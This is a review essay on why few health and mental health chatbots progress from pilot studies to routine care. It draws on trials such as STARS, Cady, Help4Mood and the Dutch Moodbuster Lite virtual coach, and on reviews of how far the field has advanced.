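# Why few healthcare chatbots get from pilot to routine care, and what low-technology design would change

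## What healthcare chatbots are, and the stages from prototype to routine care

A healthcare chatbot is a computer program that converses with people by text or speech for a health purpose. Researchers also call such programs conversational agents. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote an early one, ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. *Conversational Agents in Health Care* (Tudor Car, Dhinagaran and colleagues, 2020) describes a literature search from April 2019 that found 47 reports on health chatbots. The chatbots were most commonly used to treat and monitor patients, support health services, and educate patients.

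Many such programs reach a first test with patients, but few of those in the research literature go on to routine care, meaning normal, funded use in a health service outside any study. *Embodied Conversational Agents in Clinical Psychology* (Provoost, Lau and colleagues, 2017) proposed simpler, "low-tech" agents as a remedy, arguing that researchers could test them sooner and judge their safety more easily. An embodied conversational agent is a chatbot with a visible body or face, such as a still photograph, an animated figure or a robot.

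### Scripted and generated replies

In a scripted, or rule-based, chatbot, people write every reply in advance, and fixed rules select which one appears. The rules often form a decision tree, in which each of the user's answers leads to a particular branch. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, Kuhlmeier, Bauch and colleagues (2025) built a scripted prototype called Cady. It takes teenagers through behavioural activation, an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy in which a person with depression plans pleasant activities.

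Suppose Cady prompts a user to rate their mood from 1 to 5, and the user presses 2. The program displays the message that psychologists wrote for a low score, perhaps "That sounds like a hard day", and then an explanation of how behaviour, thoughts and feelings affect one another. Later, it prompts the user to name a pleasant activity. The user can type anything, and the conversation continues the same way whether the answer is "swimming" or "nothing".

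Other scripted chatbots make some use of typed text. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) classes a program as rule-based even if it searches a message for keywords or sorts it into a predefined intent, as long as it cannot generate its own content. If the program finds no keyword it can match, it replies with a stock line such as "Sorry, I did not understand".

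A generative chatbot writes its replies with a large language model rather than choosing them from a stored set. Developers train the model on a vast body of text to continue a passage plausibly, one word or piece of a word at a time. They steer it with a system prompt, standing instructions that accompany every turn of the conversation. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, rebuilt Cady's exercise on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Their prompt divided the session into seven phases, gave good and bad examples of dialogue for each, capped messages at 30 words and required a referral to emergency services if a user disclosed suicidal thoughts.

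Suppose a user suggests an evening nap as a pleasant activity. The model uses the prompt, the conversation so far and the new message to generate a reply such as "A nap can feel good. Which evening this week would suit you?" Nobody wrote that reply beforehand, and a second run would probably word it differently, because the team kept some randomness in the choice of words after finding that less randomness made the replies repetitive. The nap suggestion comes from the team's own test. Clinicians who read the transcripts objected that the chatbot had accepted an evening nap without checking whether it was appropriate.

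The two designs therefore need different safety checks. A psychologist can read every line of a script before a patient sees it, but can only check a sample of what a language model might say. Scripts are more rigid, though developers can give a generative chatbot some of the same structure. When early tests of the rebuilt Cady showed that freer conversation weakened its adherence to the exercise, the team made the model go through the seven phases in a fixed order. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) treats hybrids, which combine rule-based safeguards with other methods, as a separate class.

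### Development, piloting and evaluation

The UK Medical Research Council, a public funder of medical research, publishes a framework for "complex interventions", a term for treatments and services with several interacting parts. The version Provoost and colleagues used has four phases: development, piloting, evaluation and implementation. Skivington, Matthews and colleagues updated the framework in *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (2021). They call the second phase feasibility and stress that the phases need not follow in order. A team may start at any phase, go back, repeat one or stop.

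STARS, a scripted chatbot from the World Health Organization (WHO), shows what each phase involves. It teaches distressed young people techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy in ten lessons.

*Guidance on how to develop complex interventions to improve health and healthcare* (2019) defines development as the work between the first idea and formal pilot testing. *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* (Keyan, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the STARS team began without deciding whether to make an app, a website or a chatbot. The team consulted 236 adolescents in Pakistan, the West Bank and Gaza, Jamaica, South Africa and Nepal, and chose a chatbot after trying prototypes with some of them. Twenty-six teenagers in South Africa then used a first version over three rounds, and the team changed it after each round. The teenagers liked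 the content but found the preset replies restrictive. When COVID-19 ruled out a planned trial in Jordanian schools, the team adapted the material for people aged 18 to 21.

The purpose of a pilot trial is to find out whether a larger trial can and should go ahead, and how, according to the 2016 extension to the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting standard for pilot trials. In *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan*, de Graaff, Habashneh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people, half to the STARS chatbot with five short support calls from a trained helper and half to a static web page about depression and anxiety. Of the 30 people in the STARS group, 22 finished at least one lesson, 11 finished at least eight and only 4 took all five calls. Interviews revealed that the sign-up link expired within a day, a dropped internet connection forced users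 to restart a lesson, and some people were not used to registering by email. The helpers also wanted more guidance on how to run the calls. The team planned to fix these problems before the main trial.

Provoost and colleagues call the difference between piloting and evaluation "crucial". Researchers may still change the chatbot's design during piloting, but in evaluation they keep it fixed and measure clinical outcomes, such as whether depression lessens, in a more rigorous study. If the design changed during evaluation, the results could not be attributed to any one version. Researchers need to measure clinical outcomes because, as Provoost and colleagues point out, people can be fully satisfied with an agent while their depression stays as it was.

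The design of a generative chatbot is harder to fix because its wording varies between conversations, but a team can keep the system prompt and model version constant. The rebuilt Cady, for example, used the same date-stamped release of GPT-4o in every session. If a supplier replaces the model partway through a trial, the researchers are arguably testing a new intervention.

### What a randomised trial adds

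Distress tends to come and go, and people usually join a study when theirs is high, so many will feel better some weeks later whatever they receive. In the Jordanian pilot, average distress fell in both groups. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average in the STARS group was 31.5 at the start and 28.2 among those who answered the questionnaire eight weeks later. In the group with the web page, it went from 34.0 to 30.0. Without this comparison group, readers might have credited the chatbot with the three-point drop in the STARS group.

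Random assignment makes such comparisons fair because chance alone decides who gets the chatbot, so the groups should not differ in anything else on average. The pilot used random assignment, but it had 30 people in each group, so only a large effect would have had a good chance of standing out from random variation, and de Graaff and colleagues did not design the study to detect one. A full trial adds enough participants for a useful estimate of the chatbot's effect on a clinical outcome chosen in advance.

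For mental health chatbots, that outcome is often a score on the PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression or the GAD-7 questionnaire for anxiety. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms have troubled them over the past two weeks. Totals range from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean worse depression. The GAD-7 works the same way for seven symptoms of anxiety, with totals from 0 to 21.

STARS went on to a full trial. Its protocol, *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress* (2024), describes a comparison with enhanced usual care, measuring effects on depression and anxiety. Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) report in *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* that, among 344 young people, STARS improved every mental health outcome assessed, with medium-to-large effects on depression and anxiety. Two thirds of users completed at least seven lessons,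 compared with 37% in the pilot. The repairs may have contributed to this increase, but the two studies cannot establish whether they did. Participants again had calls from helpers, so the benefit reflects the combined effect of the chatbot and human support.

### Budget, owner, integration and escalation

In the fourth phase, implementation, somebody else has to take over the training, supervision and technical support that the research project supplied during the trial. Dardas and colleagues interviewed 21 people, including users, helpers and representatives of government bodies, universities and charities, about the prospects for STARS in Jordan. They concluded that routine use would need lasting funds, an institution to own the program, a fit with regulation, and coordination between government, universities and charities.

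The interviewees suggested who might run STARS, but each option had a drawback. The Ministry of Health could offer it as a first step towards more intensive treatment, but the ministry is short of staff. Charities are closer to young people, but their capacity varies, and one interviewee's organisation had let staff go after losing American aid money. Volunteers and youth leaders could spread the word, but an organisation would still have to host the software. By September 2026, STARS had completed a successful trial, but it was still undecided who would run it.

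Even a chatbot that saves money overall may fail to find a buyer. Skivington and colleagues note that those who pay for an intervention may not be those who benefit from it, which weakens the incentive to adopt it. For example, a clinic might pay for a chatbot while the savings go to the local hospital.

Integration means connecting a chatbot to a service's records, staff, referral routes and budget. Without it, a patient who needs more help has to start again elsewhere, and clinicians may never learn what the patient typed. Escalation means passing a conversation to a human when the chatbot should not handle it. The STARS helpers learn to recognise an imminent risk of suicide, and a qualified mental health professional supervises them. In the rebuilt Cady, escalation consisted of the prompt's rule about emergency services. The team ran 48 sessions with simulated users, some of whom had suicidal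 thoughts written into their descriptions, but none disclosed them in conversation, so the rule was never tested and its reliability is unknown. A referral also needs someone to receive it, which costs money.

Health services sometimes adopt interventions before the evidence is in. Provoost and colleagues acknowledge that routine practice does not always develop through the four phases, and Skivington and colleagues describe evaluations that take place during or after a rollout. A chatbot may therefore be widely used without having been well tested.

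### Three kinds of simplicity

"Low-tech" can mean several things. Provoost and colleagues meant mainly decision trees and plain graphics. A chatbot's dialogue can also be simple, with scripted replies. So can its channel, the means by which messages reach the user. SMS and ordinary phone calls work on almost any phone and require no installation. The chatbot's task can also be limited to a single job, such as confirming an appointment.

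These properties vary independently. Tudor Car and colleagues recorded the delivery channel separately from the type of dialogue, and found 23 studies of smartphone apps but only one of a chatbot that used SMS and multimedia messages. A language model doesn't need an app, because a text message can carry a generated reply as well as a stored one. Conversely, STARS uses a plain decision tree, but in Jordan it ran on a WHO-created web app that required a password and a constant internet connection. Its task was also fairly broad, covering stress, low mood, practical problems and negative thinking. Cady's developers kept its narrow task when they replaced the script with a language model.

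Separating a chatbot's dialogue, channel and task helps in diagnosing what goes wrong. In the Jordanian pilot, the expired links, email registration and lost connections were problems with the channel, which a better script would not have fixed. The complaint about preset answers was about the dialogue. Scripted replies make a chatbot easier to check, a plain channel makes it easier to reach, and a narrow task limits what it can get wrong. A project may need one of these far more than the others. The cases in the following sections differ in all three, and each account describes the dialogue, channel and task.

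## How many chatbots get past the pilot

Before proposing low-tech agents, Provoost and colleagues reviewed how far existing embodied agents for mental disorders had progressed. They searched five psychology and computer science databases for articles published up to July 2015 and found 54, describing 49 studies, more than half of them about autism. They assigned each study to one of the Medical Research Council's four phases and found that 43 of the 49 (88%) were still in development or piloting.

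### The six studies past the pilot

Five of the remaining six studies were evaluations, and they covered only four agents. Two tested the same simulated job interviewer, which let users rehearse, one with 26 adults with autism and the other with 37 people with other psychiatric disabilities. A third tested an animal "coach" in software that taught 49 children with autism to recognise faces and emotions. A fourth tested a photograph of a clinician that accompanied automated feedback in an online therapy programme (134 participants), and the fifth tested a "makeover host" on a website for people with a history of smoking (1,317 participants).

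Provoost and colleagues point out that only the photograph study compared an agent with the human support it might replace. None of the other studies compared the agent with conventional treatment or tested the same programme with and without its agent. In the smoking trial, for example, people who had the host reported cutting down on smoking more than the control group did. But the control group used a different programme, about general lifestyle, so the host itself may have contributed nothing.

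The only study in the implementation phase concerned SPARX, a fantasy game from New Zealand in which a guide character helps teach young people cognitive behavioural therapy. In focus groups, 16 young people in rural Australia discussed whether they found the game acceptable. They wanted to choose the guide's gender and did not mind its foreign accent. Provoost and colleagues classed the study as implementation because of the question it addressed, but it was not a study of an agent in routine care. They also missed stronger evidence on SPARX, including a randomised trial from 2012, because they searched only for articles that mentioned embodied agents.

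Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar (2023), in *Assistive Chatbots for healthcare*, give a different figure for the same review. They count seven studies past the pilot, six of them evaluations and one an implementation, but could not identify the implemented agent. They appear to have added up a table in which Provoost and colleagues list studies by disorder. The job-interview trial with 37 participants appears under both depression and psychotic disorders, so the sum includes it twice. The table below shows the original figures, then the figures without duplicates.

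| Disorder | Development | Piloting | Evaluation | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism spectrum | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Depression | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Anxiety | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Psychotic disorders | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Substance use | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of the rows | 25 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 53 |
| Duplicate entries | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
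| Separate studies | 22 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 49 |

The three duplicates under development come from two virtual counsellors, one for three disorders and the other for two. Removing all four duplicates brings the total to the 49 studies in the review, six of which are past the pilot.

### Clinical tests of newer chatbots

Later reviews found more clinical testing, but little of it involved generative chatbots. In a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*, Hua, Siddals and Ma examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. They distinguished bench tests of technical performance, pilot tests of whether people engage with the chatbot, and clinical efficacy tests of whether symptoms lessen. Overall, 47% of the studies tested clinical efficacy. Among studies of chatbots built on large language models, only 16% did, and 77% were still in early validation. Because the 47% includes the language-model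 studies, the share among scripted and other older designs must have been higher.

Age explains part of the difference. *Cloze* (2026), a paper about a platform for research on conversations between people and AI, cites the same review as showing that language-model chatbots rose from a negligible share of new studies before 2023 to 45% in 2024. A team that began building one in 2023 had little time to design, run and publish a trial before the review's period ended.

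The two reviews do not show that the share of chatbots past the pilot rose from 12% to 47%, because they used different criteria. Hua and colleagues included chatbots without a face or body, and their highest tier covers any test of clinical efficacy. Provoost and colleagues also required a more rigorous design before counting a study as past the pilot, and left many studies that measured patients' behaviour in the earlier phases. Hua and colleagues' scheme also has no tier for implementation, so a chatbot in daily use at a hundred clinics would rank no higher than one that had just finished a trial.

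*A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* covers 132 studies up to July 2025, 36 of which tested a system for clients on human participants. Half of those 36 had 42 participants or fewer, and 26 had no control group. Only 12 measured clinical outcomes. All but one recruited people without a diagnosed mental disorder, so they provide little evidence about how patients would fare.

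Older designs are also rarely tested in clinical care. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review with a search updated in 2025, screened 4,925 titles and abstracts and found ten studies of nine chatbots for young people in clinical care.

### Language models in working clinics

Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, looked for systems that clinics were using with real patients or staff. They searched four databases for peer-reviewed articles published between January 2015 and April 2025, and only four studies met their criteria. Two of the systems conversed with patients. One was a reception chatbot that worked alongside nurses in a trial with 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres. Repeated questions occurred in 3.2% of cases, compared with 14.4% with nurses alone. The other supported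 patients in group cognitive behavioural therapy in the UK, in a study of 244 people. The remaining two systems extracted data from hospital records and drafted messages for clinicians to send.

The search terms may have kept the number down. An article had to include a phrase such as "clinical implementation" or "routine practice" and a term for the type of study, such as "observational study". Artsi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed studies that used other words for their setting. Their search also ended before the hospital rollouts of 2026.

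Reviews of other medical software report similarly low counts. In *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, 224 of 226 studies described proofs of concept evaluated only in research settings. *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care* covers many kinds of AI tools and places 6 of 61 studies in active clinical use. Five of those six involved generative AI, the newest technology in the review. This suggests that clinics can adopt language models quickly, even before older types of systems finish their trials.

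### Public health and chronic disease

Wilson and Marasoiu (2022), in *The Development and Use of Chatbots in Public Health*, searched seven databases in the summer of 2021. They identified 1,506 records and kept 32 studies, half of them about mental health or COVID-19. Twelve of the 32 were randomised trials, but they concluded that most chatbots for counselling and therapy were still experimental or being trialled as pilots and prototypes.

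Neither 32 out of 1,506 nor 12 out of 32 is a success rate for chatbots. The 1,506 records are everything the search terms matched, including duplicates and irrelevant articles. Trials make up a larger share of the 32 studies than they would of all chatbot projects, because Wilson and Marasoiu left out untried prototypes and required evidence of an effect on health.

In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care*, ElshikhIdris, Ali and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for work from 2021 to 2025 and selected 11 studies from 235 records. Seven of the 11 had fewer than 100 participants. The largest by far was an implementation study of a WhatsApp chatbot for people with type 2 diabetes who used public health services in South Africa. It involved 8,158 people over six months but had no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether the chatbot improved their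 health.

### Chatbots outside the research literature

App stores hold many chatbots that never went through a published trial. Parmar, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Health-focused conversational agents in person-centered care*, searched Apple's and Google's stores in June and July 2020 and found 2,293 apps. They downloaded 229 that looked relevant and reviewed 78. Sixty-nine of the 78 led users through a fixed flowchart, and only six used a recognised theory or method of therapy. Twenty had faults such as irrelevant replies, frozen chats or unintelligible English. All 78 were available to the public, so by that standard they were past the pilot stage, but many had plainly not been piloted carefully.

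The review is also a poor guide to routine care because it may have excluded the chatbots that health services had adopted. Parmar and colleagues left out 103 of the downloaded apps because these required payment, a medical records number or an institutional login, or were not available in full. An app that a hospital has connected to its own records would normally require such a login. It is not known how many of the 103 belonged to a health service.

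In *Chatbots as conversational healthcare services*, Jovanović, Baez and Casati (2020) identified 158 publicly available healthcare chatbots as of August 2020, using two online chatbot directories and adding well-known examples. This was several times the 47 reports in Tudor Car and colleagues' literature search of the previous year. The 158 included 15 general symptom checkers, which question users about their complaints and suggest possible causes. Three years later, Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar wrote that they had found no commercial chatbots for consultations about physical health. They had worked mainly from the bibliographies of earlier reviews, with some Google searches, and had chosen commercial apps partly by user ratings.

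Widely used chatbots can also go largely unreported in journals. Wilson and Marasoiu mention a WHO chatbot about COVID-19 that had reportedly reached more than 12 million people, while the largest study of usage data in their review covered 36,070. *Beyond the Trial*, a review of digital self-help for depression and anxiety, notes that more than 10,000 digital mental health programs were available to the public in 2017, but it found only 11 publications on uptake or use. Researchers need to publish, but a company or health service can run a chatbot for years without publishing anything about it.

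### Why a snapshot cannot give a failure rate

Even a complete list of chatbots would not show how many projects fail, because it would mix old projects with new ones. Suppose developers had started 100 projects by 2020 and that total doubled every two years, reaching 800 by 2026. Suppose also that every project succeeds but takes six years to reach routine care. In 2026, only the first 100 would have had enough time, so a reviewer would find one in eight projects in routine care and the rest at earlier stages, although none had failed.

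More generally, if the total doubles every *D* years and each project takes *L* years, the share that has arrived is 2 to the power of −*L*/*D*. With *L* = 6 and *D* = 2, the share is 2⁻³, or one in eight. If projects took four years, it would be one in four.

A field where most projects fail could produce the same count. Suppose instead that developers had started the 800 projects at a steady rate over twelve years. By 2026, 400 of them would be at least six years old. If 100 of those had reached routine care, the other 300 would have failed or stalled, so the failure rate among projects old enough to judge would be 75%. To tell these two fields apart, researchers would have to follow a cohort (a fixed group of projects that began at about the same time) and record each one's outcome.

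The reviews in this section took snapshots of publications or app stores, so their figures don't show a chatbot's chances of getting past the pilot. Provoost and colleagues recognised that time might help and called the emerging nature of their field "a reassuring consideration", which was reasonable in 2017. By December 2026, more than eleven years had passed since their search, long enough for someone to trace the agents in the 43 early studies and find out how many had progressed beyond that stage.

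Reviews that count studies rather than chatbots can also understate success, because a successful chatbot has early-stage papers too. For example, a review that counted the development paper, pilot trial and trial protocol for STARS separately would record three studies at stages the chatbot has already passed. Reviews can overstate success as well, because teams that abandon a prototype may never publish anything about it. The sizes of these two biases are unknown, so they may not cancel out.

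### Programs followed over time

No published study appears to have taken a list of named health chatbots and checked years later which had reached routine care. Similar studies of other digital health programs mostly checked whether a program was still available, which is an easier test to pass. *eHealth interventions to support caregivers of people with dementia* traces 12 interventions from an earlier review. Five still had working websites, one under a new name, and the researchers found no current information on the other seven. *Internet-Delivered Health Interventions That Work*, a 2017 review, found that only 57 of 268 randomised trials of online self-help had both shown a health benefit and tested a program whose website still worked. Some of the other 211 trials may have tested programs that were still online but had shown no benefit.

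Commercial apps disappear too. *Stress Management Apps* rechecked 121 apps two years after first screening them and found that 46 (38%) were no longer in either app store. It had found scientific evaluations of only 11 of the 121. An app store can therefore contain many health programs at any one time even if individual programs do not last.

The most informative follow-up, *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (July 2026), covers 81 self-guided apps, not all of them chatbots. Researchers had already tested all 81 in controlled trials, so every app had got beyond a first prototype. The public could still obtain 42 of them (52%). This figure measures public availability rather than adoption into routine care, because some of the other 39 may still be in use within a health service, and an app in a store may have no connection with any service.

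The reviewers also checked whether apps with better evidence were more likely to be available, and found no clear link. The average benefit over control groups was 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) for available apps and 0.45 for unavailable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Study quality made no detectable difference to availability either.

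## The low-technology proposal and its Dutch trial

Online courses of cognitive behavioural therapy tend to work better when they are guided, meaning that a therapist or trained volunteer sends participants feedback and encouragement. Unguided courses cost less and can reach more people, but participants usually complete less of them. Provoost and colleagues were already working with an online treatment for depression when they reviewed embodied agents, and they hoped an agent could supply some of the support that unguided courses lack. Their low-tech proposal was therefore mainly about adding a character to an existing course rather than having a chatbot deliver a whole treatment.

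### The argument for simple agents

In their account, an agent has an interface through which users provide information, a model that determines the response, and a visible body. The interface may be a questionnaire or a live video feed, and the model may be a short decision tree or an algorithm that infers emotions from a user's voice and face. Elaborate agents can be more believable, but they take longer to build, require more expertise and are more likely to make mistakes, such as misunderstanding users.

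Provoost and colleagues expected simpler agents to have three advantages. Researchers could use the development time they saved to run larger studies. Designers would have to think about which features make an agent effective. Researchers could also judge more easily whether an agent was safe for patients, which would let them run trials in clinical populations and measure clinical outcomes.

The evidence for the proposal was thin. Provoost and colleagues observed that researchers had evaluated the simpler agents most thoroughly, and inferred that these were the most promising for immediate use in routine care. But simple agents are easier to evaluate, so one would expect this pattern whether or not they work better. Provoost and colleagues called only for an "additional focus" on simple agents, and still saw a use for advanced ones in screening and in experiments on the relationship between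 client and therapist.

### Help4Mood and the clinician's photograph

The review contrasts two projects. One was Help4Mood, a European system for people with depression to use between appointments. Burton, Wolters and colleagues (2012) describe its three parts in *Help4Mood*: a monitor that collected data on activity and sleep, an animated character that led short sessions of mood checks and exercises, and software that planned the sessions and produced reports for clinicians. The character spoke aloud, and a computer model of emotion adjusted its words, delivery and facial expression to the user's answers.

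Because the character was so central, researchers could not add it to a proven course and measure the difference. They would have to build a new course around it and, as Provoost and colleagues pointed out, develop and pilot that course from the beginning.

Burton, Szentagotai Tatar and colleagues (2016) aimed to recruit 52 patients in Scotland, Romania and Spain for their *Pilot randomised controlled trial of Help4Mood*, but had only 28 when time ran out. The software needed so much processing power that the team supplied it on a dedicated laptop, which discouraged regular use. Participants were supposed to use the system every day for four weeks, but none did, and the median was 10.5 sessions.

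Depression scores fell by 5.7 points with Help4Mood and by 4.2 with usual treatment alone, on a scale from 0 to 63. In such a small trial, that difference could easily be due to chance. Regular users improved by a median of 8 points and casual users by 3, but people who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep using the system. Burton and colleagues recommended redesigning it for mobile devices before any larger trial.

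Help4Mood's safety rule was much simpler than its virtual character. If a user's weekly PHQ-9 score worsened by two points or more, or the user reported more than occasional thoughts of self-harm, the program displayed a crisis plan and switched off everything except a basic mood check. One participant had to leave the trial under this rule, although they had not noticed their mood getting worse.

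The other project was the photograph study, a trial by Saskia Kelders of the University of Twente. Participants with mild to moderate depression took an online course of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for difficult thoughts while acting on what matters to them. Half had human support, and the other half had the photograph with automated feedback based on what they had done in the course. The agent was very simple, since participants could not converse with the "clinician".

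The Dutch group has described the result in two ways. In the 2017 review, Provoost and colleagues write that people with automated feedback were not significantly less involved in the course than people with human support. But in *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood* (2020), Provoost, Kleiboer and colleagues write that people with human support were more involved, though not significantly more likely to complete the course. The discrepancy matters because Kelders found that involvement predicted improvement better than adherence did.

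Other trials suggest that automated feedback can come close to human support. In *Comparing human and automated support for depression* (2015), Kelders's group found no significant difference in adherence between the two among 239 people. Depression improved by 0.89 standard deviations with automated support and 1.00 with human support. In a German trial summarised by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, which recruited 1,089 people with depression through a health insurer, standard automated feedback worked about as well as individual feedback from a counsellor.

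It is less clear that the photograph contributed anything, because Kelders's trial of 134 people had no group that received the automated feedback without it. The text alone may have produced the effect. Provoost and colleagues acknowledge that the trial offers little guidance on how to design an agent. This is a general difficulty with their proposal, because simpler agents are easier to test, but researchers learn less from those tests about more complex agents.

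They also concede that low-tech agents make for "a less realistic experience". One Help4Mood user complained that the character was not realistic enough, but another would have been happy with a cartoon animal.

### Simple to build and simple to use

In 2023, Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar similarly called for chatbots that are "simple and safe to use", together with training to build confidence among health staff and outreach to patients and the wider community. They cited a survey of 100 mental health professionals and experts, most of whom did not know which chatbots were available. Only 11% considered chatbots very important, while 23% considered them unimportant. Training and outreach matter because clinicians are unlikely to recommend a program they have never heard of, however it is designed.

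Their phrase also changes the meaning of "simple". Provoost and colleagues were mainly concerned with how an agent is built, and Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar with how easy it is to use. A generative chatbot can be easy to use, and Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar thought ChatGPT might be adapted to narrow healthcare tasks if it was rigorously checked first.

### A cartoon coach for Moodbuster Lite

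The Dutch group went on to design a low-tech virtual coach for Moodbuster Lite, a four-week online course in behavioural activation for people with low mood. It had first studied a static smiley or thumbs-up picture that appeared after users answered a question. In Interreg North-West Europe's *Clever ECAs in Dutch Moodbuster-study*, a researcher on the project asks whether advanced agents are worth "the effort, time and costs" or whether elementary ones would do.

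The course has three lessons: an introduction, an explanation of how activity affects mood, and a longer lesson on planning pleasant activities. Users read the lessons on a website. A separate smartphone app prompts them to rate their mood three times a day, or 84 times over the four weeks.

According to their 2020 protocol, Provoost and colleagues built the coach with TyranoBuilder, a tool for creating visual novels, which are games told through text and still pictures. The coach was a cartoon woman in what looked like a therapist's office, with four expressions: friendly, smiling, compassionate and questioning. They chose a cartoon partly because earlier research suggested that a realistic figure could raise expectations the program would not meet. The coach's messages appeared as text below the picture, and users clicked to continue or occasionally answered a question.

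A licensed therapist helped write the conversations, which drew on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. In the first lesson, users rated how important change was to them and how confident they felt of achieving it. After the second lesson, the program checked the latest ratings. If both were above 6, it skipped the motivational exercises. If a user had given importance an 8 and confidence a 5, it asked for a new confidence rating and offered an exercise to build confidence. If both ratings were low, it dealt with importance first.

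The team said it used conversation trees because software still made too many errors in interpreting speech and free text, and struggled to respond accurately to what people meant. It added that clinical psychologists could read a tree, that the team could check every possible conversation for inconsistencies, and that branches allowed some personalisation. Language models have since become much better at interpreting free text, but they remain harder to check than trees.

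Even this coach was not entirely rule-based. Users could write a comment at the end of each lesson, and an algorithm classified it as positive or negative to help choose the coach's next reply. A misclassified comment could lead to an unsuitable reply, but the team had written all the replies in advance.

### The three-arm trial

In the protocol, the team planned to compare 35 people who had the coach with 35 who took the same course without it. Before recruitment began, they added another 35 who would receive motivational messages through the smartphone app. These messages were less low-tech than the coach, because a reinforcement learning algorithm chose whether to inform, encourage or affirm each user based on how that user had responded before.

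Amarti, Ciharova and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood*. Between August 2021 and January 2022, they recruited from the general public through Facebook and a service that finds research volunteers. They randomly assigned 106 people, of whom 92 started the course and entered the main analysis.

| Measure | No added support | Virtual coach | Phone messages |
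|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed for adherence | 31 | 30 | 31 |
| Pages viewed for at least 15 seconds | 25.0 | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Mood ratings | 52.4 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 67.5 | 66.1 | 63.3 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 |

Neither kind of support made a statistically significant difference to adherence, whether or not the analysis included the 14 people who never started. Only nine of the 92 completed every lesson. Changes in depression and motivation also did not differ between the groups.

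The page counts may slightly overstate how well the coach did, because its conversations added pages to the course. According to the protocol, the version with the coach had 55 pages, seven more than the control group's 48. If those lengths stayed the same in the trial, people with the coach viewed 42% of their pages on average and people without it viewed 52%. That difference could still be due to chance, but it shows no sign of a benefit from the coach.

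All three groups rated usability just below 68, the usual threshold for good usability. Of the 25 people who gave a reason for not finishing, ten found the course too time-consuming, nine found the platform too complex, four did not find it helpful and two found it confronting. One person wrote, "I didn't understand in what order I had to continue". The coach's dialogue was simple, but the course required a website, an app and a login, and an encouraging character could do little about those.

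### What the trial could detect

A trial with 35 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect is at least about 0.67 standard deviations. With the 30 or 31 people per group in the main analysis, the effect would have to be about 0.72 standard deviations, or roughly nine extra pages. Amarti and colleagues call the trial exploratory and acknowledge that its size may partly explain the lack of significant differences.

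The coach's estimated effect on pages viewed, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.15 standard deviations. (The paper prints −0.015, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) The 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.65 to 0.36, or from about eight fewer pages to four or five more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

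Amarti and colleagues cite a trial in which a chatbot did have an effect. Among employees in Japan whose depressive symptoms fell short of a diagnosis, adding an automated chatbot to an online course raised completion from 19.2% (14 of 73) to 34.8% (24 of 69). The estimate is imprecise, and the true improvement could be anywhere from negligible to a tripling of the completion rate. Taken at face value, the gain equals about 0.4 standard deviations. A trial as small as the Dutch one would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three. Detecting it reliably would take around 100 people per group. The two trials therefore contradict each other less than their headline results suggest.

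The choice of participants may also have hidden a benefit. The Dutch team excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9 or reported any suicidal thoughts. The remaining participants had mild symptoms or none, and Amarti and colleagues suggest that they were already too motivated to need encouragement. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because people who view fewer than half of a course's pages could still view many more.

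The participants were also unusual in that about 87% were women, and nearly all of those who gave their education had studied at a university or university of applied sciences. *An individual participant data meta-analysis of predictors of adherence to internet-based interventions* pooled 71 trials of online courses for depression and found lower adherence among men and people with less education. The trial therefore included few of the people who most often drop out.

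The coach was also poorly placed to keep people from dropping out. It was available only after login and appeared mainly at the beginning and end of lessons, so someone who never started, or who gave up in the middle of the first lesson, would get little or no encouragement from it. The control group may have had some of the same encouragement, because the protocol describes motivational exercises as part of the first lesson itself.

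### The three advantages after eight years

More than eight years passed between the proposal in May 2017 and the trial's publication in December 2025. The hoped-for larger studies did not follow from this work. The trial was a pilot, and at 106 people it was smaller than the Kelders trial that had inspired it. The software does not seem to have been the main cause of delay, because the protocol was ready by October 2019, but recruitment started almost two years later, and nearly four more years passed between the end of recruitment and publication.

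Recruitment was also difficult in ways that a simpler agent would not have fixed. The ethics committee required written consent by post, and only 140 of the 560 people who expressed interest reached the eligibility assessment. The German trial of automated feedback was ten times as large, perhaps because a health insurer gave the researchers access to its members. Moodbuster Lite's volunteers did not come through a clinic or insurer, so its trial also did not show whether a health service would adopt the coach.

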